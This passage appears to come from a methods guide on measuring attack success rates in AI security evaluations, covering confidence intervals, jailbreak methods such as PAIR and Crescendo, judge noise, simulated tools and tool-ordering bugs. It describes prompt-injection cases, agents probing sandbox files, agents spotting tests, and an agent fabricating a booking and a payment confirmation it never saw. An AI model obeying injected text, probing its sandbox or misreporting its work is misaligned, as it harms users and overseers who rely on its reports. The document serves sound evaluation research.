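The familiar 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for success rates near 0 or 1. After no successes in 100 runs the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

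$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 30 successes in 100 trials, this gives an interval of 21.9% to 39.6%. The trials can be single attempts at $n$ independent cases or $n$ attempts at the same case. With several attempts at each of many cases, the right starting point is the share of successful attempts for each case.

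To plan an experiment, one can set the margin $m$ and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

A margin of five points at $p=0.5$, where the variance is largest, requires 385 independent trials. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

Defences often produce no successes at all. The largest plausible $p$ is then the one at which $n$ failures in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

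$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero successes in 100 runs thus give an upper bound of about 3%, and claiming a rate below 1% requires about 300 runs without a success. (The Wilson interval reaches 3.7% for 100 runs because it is two-sided.) The runs must also be independent. Suppose 10% of an attacker's possible emails always work and the rest always fail. A test with ten emails has a 35% chance of including none that work, and running each email ten times would then produce 100 failures and an apparent upper bound of 3%.

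### One success in ten attempts, or ten in ten

An attacker who can send the same email every day needs it to work only once. If attempts are independent, an email with success probability $p$ succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, and every time with probability $p^k$. The rates for the whole test are these probabilities averaged over the emails.

When half the emails have $p=0.6$ and half have $p=0$, the results for ten attempts differ greatly from the single-attempt ASR.

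| Measure | Correct value | If every email had $p=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single attempt | 30% | 30% |
| At least one success in ten | 50% | 97% |
| Ten successes in ten | 0.3% | 0.0006% |

The right-hand column is calculated by putting the average ASR into the formulas. It is badly wrong because half the emails never work, however often the attacker sends them. Whenever success probabilities differ between cases, using the average overstates the chance of at least one success and understates the chance of an unbroken run. A published single-attempt ASR is therefore not enough to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker. The calculation also depends on how the successes are distributed over the cases, which can only be measured by repeating each case.

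Testing large values of $k$ directly takes many runs. Monteuuis and colleagues describe a method by Feng and colleagues that fits a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success probabilities. It can use 100 samples to predict the rate of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Monteuuis and colleagues adapt it to predict the rate of success on every attempt. This kind of extrapolation depends heavily on the shape of the curve near zero, because an email with $p=0.001$ usually looks harmless in 100 attempts but has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

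The right measure depends on the threat. If a single leaked password is a disaster and the attacker can keep trying, the relevant measure is the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts. Single-attempt ASR suits an attacker who gets one chance, for instance because the user will notice a failed attempt. The probability of ten successes in ten attempts measures how dependable an attack is, and a low value gives a defender little reassurance.

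### Noise from the target and noise from the judge

A verdict can change between repeated runs because the target model answers differently or because the scorer labels the same answer differently. When the scorer is an LLM judge, the experimenter can separate these causes only by saving the responses and judging each one more than once.

Monteuuis and colleagues studied this with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They used four attack methods:

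- Best-of-N generates many altered versions of a request until one works.
- PAIR has a language model rewrite the prompt after each failure.
- TAP does the same but explores several lines of rewriting as a tree.
- Crescendo leads the target towards the harmful request over several turns.

The five targets were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the two judges were versions of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten, instead of one out of one, lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

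Monteuuis and colleagues were motivated by the complaint that jailbreaks often fail when an attacker sends them again. They open with a prompt that worked in only five of ten attempts, although its method had a published ASR of 80%. They attribute the whole drop to the judge, because the ASR was the same for ten verdicts as for one when the judge ran at temperature 0. The ten verdicts were evidently on the same response, so this result doesn't show whether jailbreaks fail when sent again. Raising the judge's temperature to 1 lowered the ASR by 15 to 54 points, with the largest fall, from 86% to 32%, for Crescendo with ten verdicts. The target's temperature changed the ASR by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction.

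Requiring ten harmful verdicts to correct for judge noise also lowers the measured ASR. In an example from the same study, a judge always labels seven of ten responses harmful and labels the other three harmful half the time. A single pass gives an ASR anywhere from 70% to 100%. Averaging many passes gives 85%, whereas requiring ten harmful verdicts gives almost exactly 70%, because it counts nearly every borderline response as safe. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes the labels repeatable, but they may still be wrong. Only a check against human labels can show which figure is closest to the truth.

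If the harness generates $K$ responses per case and the judge labels each of them $M$ times, the variance formula gains a third term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{V_{\text{target}}}{K} + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{KM}\right)$$

$V_{\text{target}}$ measures how much the responses to one case differ in their chance of being labeled harmful, and $V_{\text{judge}}$ measures how much the label varies for a fixed response. Sampling more responses reduces both terms, while labeling the same responses again reduces only $V_{\text{judge}}$. An agent benchmark that checks the final state of the mailbox with a deterministic function has no judge term.

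Searching for an attack also biases its measured success rate. Suppose a generator tries prompts that each have a 10% chance of working and keeps the first that succeeds. The saved prompt has worked in its only run, but it will work in only 10% of later runs. Monteuuis and colleagues found a similar effect with a judge's verdicts. When the search accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts, the ASR in the later ten-verdict test was 12 to 30 points higher than when it accepted a prompt after one. An experimenter should therefore measure a saved attack with new runs, excluding the one that found it.

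All of these figures are imprecise. The study's main text refers to a set of ten prompts, but an appendix gives 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. With ten prompts, one changed verdict moves the ASR by ten points. Most of the reported percentages are even numbers, which would fit ten prompts with five seeds. The appendix's Wilson intervals also treat each prompt-seed pair as an independent trial, which is the pooling mistake described above. The finding that judge noise can be large seems safe because the curves were flat at temperature 0 in every combination. The advice that papers need not report the target's temperature is harder to accept, because changing that temperature moved the ASR by up to 18 points.

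### Repeated runs of whole agents

Agents have more opportunities to vary than chatbots because they make a series of decisions. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each as autonomous attackers against a honeypot, a server made vulnerable on purpose. The server had a web shop open to SQL injection (database commands typed into a search field), a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone read a list of credentials. A full success meant breaking into all three services within 25 turns.

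| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Most common other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 8 runs ended within the first few turns |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Server overload cut 39 runs short |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 23 runs reached the turn limit |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 52 runs ended with a premature report of completion |

A single run of any of these models could have suggested that it always succeeds or always fails. Even 100 runs leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and the margin is about 18 points with 30 runs, the minimum that Erdem recommends. The study also has only one target ($N = 1$), so it gives a good estimate of each model's chance of success against this server but doesn't show how that chance varies between servers.

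Claude's success rate depends heavily on how runs interrupted by server errors are counted. Of 1,135 calls to Anthropic's servers, 91 returned an overload error. The harness did not retry these calls and logged them as refusals, so an early draft of the paper reported a 42% refusal rate. Erdem corrected this after reading the logs and finding that every supposed refusal was the same error message. The errors affected 42 of the 100 runs. Three of those still reached full success, as did all 58 unaffected runs. Claude's success rate is therefore 61% if the other 39 affected runs count as failures, and 100% if all 42 are excluded. Erdem considers the 61% unbiased because the errors had nothing to do with the model's behaviour, but counting interrupted attacks as failures lowers the rate whatever caused the interruption. The 100% may be slightly too high, since long and difficult runs make more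 calls and are therefore more likely to meet an error and be excluded. Retrying the failed calls would have avoided the problem.

The overload also meant that the runs were not independent. Claude's SQL injection succeeded in 84% of the first 50 runs and 54% of the last 50, a difference that could be mistaken for a change in the model. The harness also never set Claude's temperature, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0 while the other three models ran at 0.3. Repetition did not reveal this mistake because it was the same in all 100 runs.

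Agents can also reach the same verdict by different routes. In 100 runs, GPT-4o-mini went through the attack phases in 98 different sequences. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times per combination, to measure which parts of a run vary. The tools were simulated and deterministic, so all the variation came from the models, which ran at temperature 1.0.

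The study compares every pair of runs in two ways. Tool sequence similarity counts the tool names one must insert, delete or replace to turn one run's sequence into the other's, divides that count by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. Argument consistency is calculated at each step by dividing the number of values both runs pass to the tools by the number of distinct values across the two runs. If two runs both read the inbox and then send the same text to different addresses, their tool sequence similarity is 1. The sending calls contain three distinct values, the text and the two addresses, and share only the text, so their argument consistency is one third.

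Across all tasks, tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. Vague requests lowered argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. The final texts matched less than 5% of the time, so comparing texts would show a difference on almost every rerun.

Yagubyan found that tasks with similar tool sequences had more correct results (90% against 61%), while differences in arguments hardly mattered. The paper proposes sequence similarity as an easy-to-measure indicator of reliability, but it would be a poor indicator for security. None of the 19 tasks contained an attack, and in ordinary work "Alice" and "alice" usually mean the same contact. In the email case, the user's legitimate message and the attacker's use the same sending tool, and the verdict depends on the recipient's address.

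### Why temperature 0 is no shortcut

Repeats are expensive, but Miller advises against replacing them with a single run per case at temperature 0, unless temperature 0 is the setting one wants to study. Temperature 0 removes the term in the variance formula that repeats would have reduced, but it also changes every $p$, which changes the ASR and the variance between cases.

In the population where half the emails have $p=0.6$ and half have $p=0$, the rounding described in the previous section would raise the measured ASR from 30% to 50% and the variance between cases from 0.09 to 0.25. With 100 emails, the standard error would be 5.0 points, which is larger than with a single attempt per email at temperature 1. Miller gives a similar example of bias, in which the probabilities of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1. The average probability is two thirds,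 but the score at temperature 0 is three quarters.

When an attack depends on several decisions in a row, greedy decoding can distort its success rate by more than rounding would. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the agent takes the attacker's option at three successive steps, each with a probability of 60%. At temperature 1, the attack succeeds 22% of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the more likely option, so the attack succeeds every time.

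Another way to remove sampling noise, which Miller recommends, is to read the probability of the decisive token directly. If the email agent's next token is either the start of a summary or the start of the attacker's call, recording a probability of 0.27 for the call is as good as an unlimited number of samples. This works only if the provider reveals token probabilities and the model outputs that token without first writing out its reasoning. Most agent experiments do not meet both conditions, so they need repeated runs at the temperature used in deployment.

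### Aliases, snapshots and silent updates

Everything so far assumes that the model stays the same while the experiment runs. Providers usually offer a model under an alias, such as gpt-4o, which can point to a newer version at any time. They often also offer dated snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13. OpenAI says it does not change a dated snapshot in ways that would affect its answers. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights, so they can check this only by testing the model's behaviour over time.

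Security research has paid little attention to the problem. Evertz and colleagues examined all 72 papers on LLMs and security that appeared at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers from a team of 15 checked each paper for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances found in them. The most common pitfall was model ambiguity, meaning too little detail to identify the exact model. It was fully present in 53 papers and partly present in nine more, and none of these 62 papers mentioned it.

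Versions of the same model can give very different results. Evertz and colleagues repeated an experiment on detecting hateful posts from a paper that named its model only as GPT-4. One version, gpt-4-0613, detected 82% of the hateful posts, while gpt-4-0125-preview detected 41%. The newer GPT-4.1 detected 62%. In a second test, they hid a secret key in each model's instructions and tried to extract it with 1,000 prompts of 16 types. Success rates differed noticeably between snapshots of the same OpenAI model, most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open-weight models can vary too. Heavily quantized copies, with 2 or 3 bits per weight, appeared easier to attack, and Microsoft has updated the published weights of one of its Phi-3 models under the same name. The remedy is to record the snapshot or endpoint version and the access date for a hosted model, and the commit identifier and quantization for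 an open-weight one.

An experimenter can look for silent updates by rerunning a fixed set of cases at intervals. A changed verdict on a single case is weak evidence of an update, because many verdicts change even when the model does not. Two attempts at a case with success probability $p$ give different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$. In the running example this averages 0.24, so about 24 of 100 verdicts would differ between two runs of the same emails. The rerun floor is the share of verdicts that differ in a rerun with every declared setting unchanged.

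The overall ASR is more informative. Because both runs use the same emails, the variance between emails cancels out. With one attempt per email, the difference between two ASRs has a standard error of 4.9 points, so only a shift of about ten points or more would stand out. With ten attempts per email, a shift of about three points would. Such a shift could come from a change in the model, the provider's safety filters or, as in Erdem's runs, the load on the servers. When an experiment compares two defences, alternating between them throughout the collection period prevents a change halfway through from affecting only one of them.

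### What happens when outsiders rerun published experiments

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to reproduce published experiments on hosted models. They started with 85 articles from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and only five of the 18 could be run. The team repeated each study up to 30 times, within a budget of $500, and checked whether the published values fell inside the range that covered 95% of its own results. Two of the five studies were partly reproducible and the other three were not reproducible.

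The largest gap was in a study of translating programs between languages. It reported a success rate of 79.9% for translations from Python, while 15 new runs gave a range of 45.6% to 55.3%. The article specified the model only as "GPT-4", and Angermeir and colleagues used the June 2023 snapshot. They also had to rebuild the software environment, so the gap may not be entirely due to the model. Random variation between runs cannot explain the gap, because the highest of the 15 results was 56%.

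Rerunning an experiment can change which method performs better, as well as the absolute numbers. A study of automatic code summaries found that its method of enriching the prompt beat a simpler baseline in all the languages compared. In the reruns, the method was still slightly ahead for Java but fell behind for Python and PHP. The article did not state which version of GPT-3.5 Turbo it used. The equivalent in a security experiment would be a guardrail that reduces the ASR on one model snapshot and raises it on the next.

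A result could pass the test and still be unreliable. In a study of vulnerability detection that counted as partly reproducible, the precision of one configuration ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so widely different published values would have passed. In a study of log analysis, the results hardly varied, and a published score of 0.881 failed because the lowest score in the reruns was 0.897. A reproduction should therefore state in advance how large a difference matters, as well as test whether the difference exceeds the noise.

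Most of the obstacles were unrelated to language models. Of the 18 candidates, six lacked files and six had problems with the versions of supporting software. About half of the articles with a badge certifying reusable artefacts no longer met the badge's requirements a year later. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, likewise found that such badges do not guarantee the code will run.

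The one obstacle specific to hosted models was retirement, which affected five of the 18. Recording the exact snapshot name does not help once the provider stops serving that snapshot. Others can still use stored responses to check the scoring, but not to find out how the model would have reacted to a new attack. Angermeir and colleagues suggest also running the same experiment on an open-weight model, which half of the 85 articles had not done. Others can then rerun the experiment on that model, though it cannot replace the retired one. Evertz and colleagues found that 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed extended conclusions from the models tested to other models without enough evidence. They consider this especially risky in security, where an attack or defence may depend on the behaviour of one model.

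## Simulated tools and services around a real model

An experimenter can keep the real model and simulate everything around it, including the inbox, the files, the websites and the people it talks to. The replacements can be ordinary programs that store data, or a second language model that makes up each tool's reply. Every run can then start from the same mailbox, and an email to the attacker reaches nobody. The model's choices still vary, as they did when Yagubyan ran six models with deterministic tools.

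### Coded services with stored state

In the coded version of the email case, the mailbox is a set of tables in a small database. The harness loads the two emails, one of them the attacker's, and saves a snapshot. When the model calls the reading tool, the program returns the newest messages from the database. If the model then sends the word "confirmation" to the outside address, the program adds a row to the table of sent messages. The scorer compares the database with the snapshot, finds the new row and records a successful attack. The harness restores the snapshot before the next run.

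Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, describe such a service with two functions:

$$s' = T(s, a; \xi), \qquad o = O(s, a; \xi)$$

Here $s$ is the stored state before the call, $a$ is the call, $\xi$ is the runtime inputs such as the current time, $s'$ is the state after the call, and $o$ is the reply. The same state, call and runtime inputs always give the same reply. If a harness restores the mailbox but lets the program stamp each message with the current time, it fixes $s$ but not $\xi$, and the new timestamp becomes part of the model's input.

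A simulated service can be repeatable and still behave differently from the real one. To test office agents in *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that imitate Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. They captured 169 request–response pairs from real accounts and compared the real responses with those of their programs, checking the fields, the types of value and the effects on stored data. They found and fixed 11 recurring classes of bugs and documented 65 quirks of the real interfaces.

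The most frequent bug was that, after a change, the copy returned the complete object, while the real service returns only a few fields. In other cases the copy returned an empty value for a field that the real service leaves out, or a stored number where the real service computes a new one. These differences can matter because the model reads what the copy returns. If the email agent only labels a message and the copy returns the whole text, the agent reads the attacker's instructions earlier than it would with the real service.

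The checks did not cover all of the Gmail copy, which has 62 endpoints (separate operations that a program can request) but only 33 captured pairs, so at least 29 endpoints had no real response to match. The copies also leave out rate limits, delays and simultaneous access by several users. Li and colleagues cannot say whether cruder copies would have given different scores, so it is still an assumption that the extra realism improves a security result.

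Another problem with such comparisons is that a copy may return an error only because its database lacks a user who exists in the real account. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personal applications, therefore reconstructs the state that preceded each recorded real call, loads it into the copy and then compares the replies.

Coded services also put the experiment's data on a machine that the agent can explore. All six models in ClawsBench probed the test system. Some agents tried to open the calendar's database file directly, first with a command-line program and then through Python. File permissions stopped them, and no bypass succeeded in any of the 7,224 runs. An agent with access to the mailbox file could have changed the mailbox without calling a tool, and a monitor that checks tool calls would have missed the change.

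### A language model that invents the replies

Coding a simulated service takes work for every tool. *Gecko* (2026) describes hand-written tools as precise within the uses they were designed for but hard to extend to others. Ruan, Dong and colleagues avoided this work with ToolEmu (*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, 2023), in which a language model receives a tool's description and the agent's call, then writes what the tool might have returned. The benchmark covered 311 tools in 144 test cases. A model-based evaluator looked for dangerous behaviour, and human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it identified would be valid in the real world. This figure does not cover failures that ToolEmu missed.

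In the email case, when the agent asks to read the inbox, the simulator writes two emails. The experimenter has to put the attacker's message in the simulator's instructions and rely on the simulator to reproduce it faithfully. When the agent calls the sending tool, the simulator writes "Message sent", but there is no mailbox to update. The agent will later find the message in the sent folder only if the simulator takes the earlier call into account.

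Errors in the simulated tools' replies can bias the measured attack success rate (ASR). Suppose the real model obeys the attacker's email 30% of the time, but the simulator omits the attacker's request in one run in ten. The measured ASR will be 27%, and more runs will not correct the error.

Recent security research still uses ToolEmu's environment. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, studied attacks that enter an agent's conversation history, memory or saved skills during one request and take effect during a later one. They used 330 tools, with DeepSeek-v3.2 writing the replies. They then tested the same kinds of attack in OpenCode, a real agent framework, with tools that actually handled files, queried a database and sent data to a local test server. Averaging over the three places where the malicious text can persist gives these success rates for one model, Qwen3.5-Plus:

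| Attack | Invented replies | Executable tools |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction that waits for a later request | 24% | 46% |
| An instruction to ask the user for missing information and then misuse it | 27% | 14% |
| False information that a later request relies on | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 37% | 40% |

The averages are close, but the rates for waiting instructions and for requests for missing information differ by about a factor of two, in opposite directions. The tasks also differed between the two experiments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of inventing the replies. Isolating it would require running the same cases with both sets of tools.

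Newer simulators add checks around the language model. *ParaAgent* (2026) uses fixed rules to reject malformed calls and inject occasional network failures, then passes valid calls to a model trained on real request–response pairs. *Gecko* adds a component that tracks the task's state. *SynthTools* (2025) uses a language model both to check the arguments and to write the reply. Its developers inspected some replies by hand and had another language model judge thousands more. Such a judge can spot a malformed reply, but it cannot establish that a plausible reply is correct without a response from the real service.

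### Why a prompt cannot make the simulator deterministic

Telling the simulator to "be deterministic" and return the same output for the same call may make one reply more likely, but the decoder still samples from the resulting probabilities. Even at temperature 0, a hosted simulator is subject to the same rounding and batching effects as the agent. The simulator also cannot check its replies against those from other runs, because they are not in its input.

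Storing the replies works better. *ParaAgent* caches the simulator's outputs and reuses them, mainly to reduce the cost of training. For a security experiment, the cache would also need to account for the state. If it matched only the call, an agent that deleted the attacker's email and read the inbox again would still see the email. Agents also phrase their calls differently from run to run, so a rerun can still produce calls that aren't in the cache.

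Even a perfectly repeatable simulator can give wrong answers. Liu and colleagues tested seven language models as simulators on 400 tool calls. They gave each model the tool's code and the exact state before the call, and asked for the tool's reply and a list of changes to the state. They compared these answers with the results of running the code. When a call changed nothing, every model predicted the resulting state correctly at least 97.5% of the time.

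Calls that did change the state were much harder. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the new state correctly for 22% of calls that made one or two changes, 8.5% of those that made three to six, and 4% of those that made seven to twelve. Its replies to the agent were still right more than three quarters of the time for calls that made up to six changes. The agent could therefore receive a normal confirmation while the simulated mailbox was wrong, and a scorer that checks the mailbox would record the wrong verdict.

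The scoring was strict, because one wrong value anywhere in the state counted as a failure, and some values, such as clock times, may not have been predictable from the information supplied. But the models had the full state and the code, whereas a simulator that has only the conversation must also work out what has changed so far.

### How a predicted execution departs from a real one

The same problem arises with world models, which are trained to predict how an environment will respond to an action. An agent could use one to preview a terminal command before running it on a real computer. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested two such models with 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven weaknesses. They compared each prediction with a real run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect.

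| Weakness | Example | Correct output, Qwen-AgentWorld | Correct output, Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | A calculation that takes more than an hour | 48% | 31% |
| Results that vary | Three processes racing to write a letter | 31% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge | An option that only newer software accepts | 41% | 9% |
| Outside conditions | The state of a network connection | 5% | 11% |
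| Long output | A word printed a million times | 25% | 16% |
| Misleading code | A familiar search method with one step reversed | 91% | 31% |
| Injected instructions | A comment demanding the output "error" | 96% | 55% |

Overall, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the output correctly for 48% of the scripts and Code World Model for 23%. Imgrund and colleagues designed the scripts to cause mistakes, so these figures describe difficult cases, not typical use.

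In the race between three processes, the letters arrived as YXZ in the real run. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted XYZ, the order in the script, and made the same kind of prediction in several other cases. Another real run could have produced XYZ, so a mismatch with one run does not prove that the prediction was impossible. More seriously, a simulator that always produces the same order cannot reveal any attack that works only when the processes finish in a different one. A good simulator would produce each order about as often as a real computer does.

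Both world models were also biased towards success. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure, for 97% of scripts that finished normally but only 31% of the 13 that ended in an error. In a security test, a simulated sending tool with this bias could show a message as sent when the real service would have rejected it, which would inflate the ASR.

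Prompt injection creates another problem because the attacker's text also reaches the simulator. Code World Model followed the injected comment in the example above and returned "error" instead of the script's result. In the email case, a simulator might follow the attacker's instruction and report that it had sent a message when the agent had only tried to read the inbox. A scorer that relied on the simulator's replies would then record a successful attack, even though the agent never proposed sending a message.

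### The same scenarios in two environments

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea examined whether results hold when the environment changes. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes 12 office and customer-service scenarios in which an agent might leak sensitive data without an attacker. Each institute built its own environment and ran every scenario ten times with each of three unnamed models. Both used the same scoring criteria and LLM judge.

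Model B came first in Singapore and last in Korea for the share of fully correct runs on the six scenarios designed in Singapore:

| Model | Fully correct, Singapore | Fully correct, Korea | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |

Model B's correctness fell by 23 points, more than twice the standard error for two sets of 60 runs, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the drop. The environments differed in their tools, run-length limits and how the agent contacted the user, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. The finding that Model B was the safest is more convincing than the ranking by correctness because it held in both environments.

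Another language model played the user in both environments. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, it began to act as the assistant, for example by offering to look for the meeting notes itself. The conversations generally recovered within a few turns, with no apparent effect on the scores. The simulated user did more damage when it invented facts. In one flight-booking run, the agent reported that it could not find the reservation details, and the simulated user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price, which the agent then used. Giving the simulated user more background reduced such errors.

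### When a model recognises the test

A model may act on clues that its environment is simulated. Baek and colleagues found explicit signs of this only in the flight-booking scenario, and rarely there. In one run, the website rejected the payment card, and the agent concluded that it was on a test or demo site and looked for a test payment button. In another, the booking site did not open. The agent wrote that it would simulate the booking "since this is a demo/test environment", invented a reservation and began adding the flights to the calendar. The verdict in such a run is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a booking it took to be real.

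Searching the transcripts for such remarks gives only a minimum count, because a model can respond to a clue without mentioning it. The direction of the bias is also uncertain. A model that suspects a test may follow its safety rules more carefully, which lowers the ASR, or treat the consequences as imaginary and act more freely, which raises it.

A clue can also change behaviour without the model recognising a test. The coded services in ClawsBench displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled". In the OpenClaw harness, GPT-5.4 stopped because of this warning in 39 runs across 21 tasks, but in the Codex harness it saw the same warning and carried on. With full instructions in OpenClaw, it had the lowest rate of unsafe actions of the six models, at 7%, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to excessive refusals. Running the same cases with and without the warning would show how much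 of the apparent safety was due to the warning.

Researchers can also look directly for clues that an environment is simulated. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a prompt for a detector model to judge whether a tool result is real or written by a language model, with roughly equal numbers of each. A second prompt is for judging which of two transcripts of the same task came from a real environment. If the detector does much better than chance, the simulation has recognisable flaws. A score near chance is less conclusive, because the model under test may pick up clues that the detector misses.

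### Live tools and missing safeguards

Using real services avoids having to simulate them accurately, but the agent's mistakes then have real consequences. The Korean institute connected its agents to a working Slack workspace because Slack was hard to reproduce locally. In one flight-booking run, an agent claimed to have seen a payment confirmation that never appeared in the tool output, then created two real Google Calendar events for the unconfirmed flights.

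Cybersecurity tests could cause much greater harm. An agent told to break into a simulated company may attack a real one instead if a misconfigured test leaves it connected to the internet. Before the model starts, the harness therefore needs to check separately that connections to outside addresses fail.

In a properly isolated simulation, experimenters can study attacks that would be unacceptable on real targets. They may also switch off a provider's safeguards to see what the model would do without them. Suppose that a model attacks simulated companies outside its assigned task in 30% of runs when the provider's detectors for dangerous cyber activity are switched off.

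That 30% would describe the model running against simulated targets with one of its guardrails, the detectors, switched off, so it would not estimate how often the deployed product does this. Switching the detectors back on would probably lower the rate. The simulated targets could bias it either way, because the model may act more freely if it recognises the simulation, and real targets may be easier or harder to attack. Repeating the runs with the detectors on would measure the effect of the guardrail but not the effect of the simulated targets.

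## Seeds and orderings in the test program that change verdicts

Even on a deterministic server, the harness can change a verdict by listing an agent's tools in a different order. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found this problem in a popular benchmark. The benchmark's results can repeat exactly and still depend on a number unrelated to the agent, the attack or the defence.

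### How a hash seed orders the tools

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests ten kinds of agent, each with two harmless tools. Each agent is tested with 40 attacker tools, one at a time, which gives 400 test cases. In each case, the attacker injects an instruction to use the attacker tool. If the agent calls it, the simulated tool returns a text that the scorer detects and counts as a successful attack.

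Before the agent acts, ASB's harness puts the names of the agent's tools into a Python set, which has no defined order, and converts the set into a list. The order of the list depends on each name's hash, a number that Python computes from the name's letters and a random hash seed. Python draws a new seed each time it starts, unless the experimenter fixes it with the PYTHONHASHSEED setting. ASB does not fix the seed, so two runs of the same benchmark can list the tools in different orders.

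Seeding Python's random-number generator does not fix the order of a set of strings. The bug report *Random.seed does not affect string hash randomization leading to non-intuitive results* contains a short program that sets that seed to 6, draws an item from a set of strings, and gets a different result on each run. Python developer vstinner (2019) set PYTHONHASHSEED to 42, printed a set of eight letters several times, and got the same order each time.

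In one ASB case, the agent acts as a psychological counsellor and the attacker's tool is called DiagnosisManipulation. Bounite and Iklassov ran this case twice with Llama-3.1-8B on the same deterministic server. The attack failed when one hash seed put the attacker's tool last in the list, and succeeded when another put it first.

### How many verdicts change

Seven open-weight models were tested as agents at temperature 0, with three to six hash seeds each. Repeating a run with the same seed on the same running server changed no verdicts, but changing the seed changed some.

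| Agent | Verdicts that differ between two seeds, average | Largest difference between two seeds | Range of ASR across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 17.0% | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 10.5% | 1.8 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.0% | 7.0% | 2.5 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.1% | 6.3% | 2.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.0% | 4.2% | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5% | 3.2% | 1.5 points |
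| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.5 points |

The ASR varies much less than the individual verdicts because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Gemma-3-27B had the same ASR, 8.2%, under two seeds even though the verdicts differed in 28 of the 400 cases. Fourteen attacks must have succeeded only under the first seed and another fourteen only under the second.

These figures are lower bounds, because Bounite and Iklassov tried only a few of the possible seeds. For Llama-3.1-8B, the verdict varied across the five seeds in 27.2% of cases, nearly twice the average for two seeds.

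There is strong evidence that the tool order causes the changes. Bounite and Iklassov compared each case under each pair of seeds, 20,770 comparisons in all. None of the 1,313 changed verdicts occurred in the 5,439 comparisons where both seeds happened to produce the same tool order.

Two other benchmarks depended less on the hash seed. InjecAgent lists its tools in a fixed order, and changing the seed changed none of 397 verdicts. In AgentDojo, the seed affects the order of simulated participants, which changes what the agent sees in only 35 of 726 cases. Llama-3.1-8B's outcome changed in six of those 35. The large effects therefore come from one benchmark, although any harness that passes its inputs through an unordered set could have the same fault.

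Two copies of the same server, started with identical options and the same hash seed, gave different verdicts in 116 of 397 InjecAgent cases. One copy had compiled its computation graph (the plan for running the model's operations) and the other had loaded it from a cache. Bounite and Iklassov suspect that the two copies used different kernels and so rounded differently, but they did not isolate the cause. They made their other comparisons within one running server, or first checked that two servers gave identical results.

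### Why sorting the tools is not a neutral repair

Sorting the tools by name would stop the hash seed from affecting their order, but in ASB it would also favour the attacker. All 400 attacker tools have names that start with a capital letter, such as DiagnosisManipulation, while the 20 harmless tools have lower-case names with underscores. Capitals come before lower-case letters in ASCII, so sorting puts the attacker's tool first in every case and reverse sorting puts it last.

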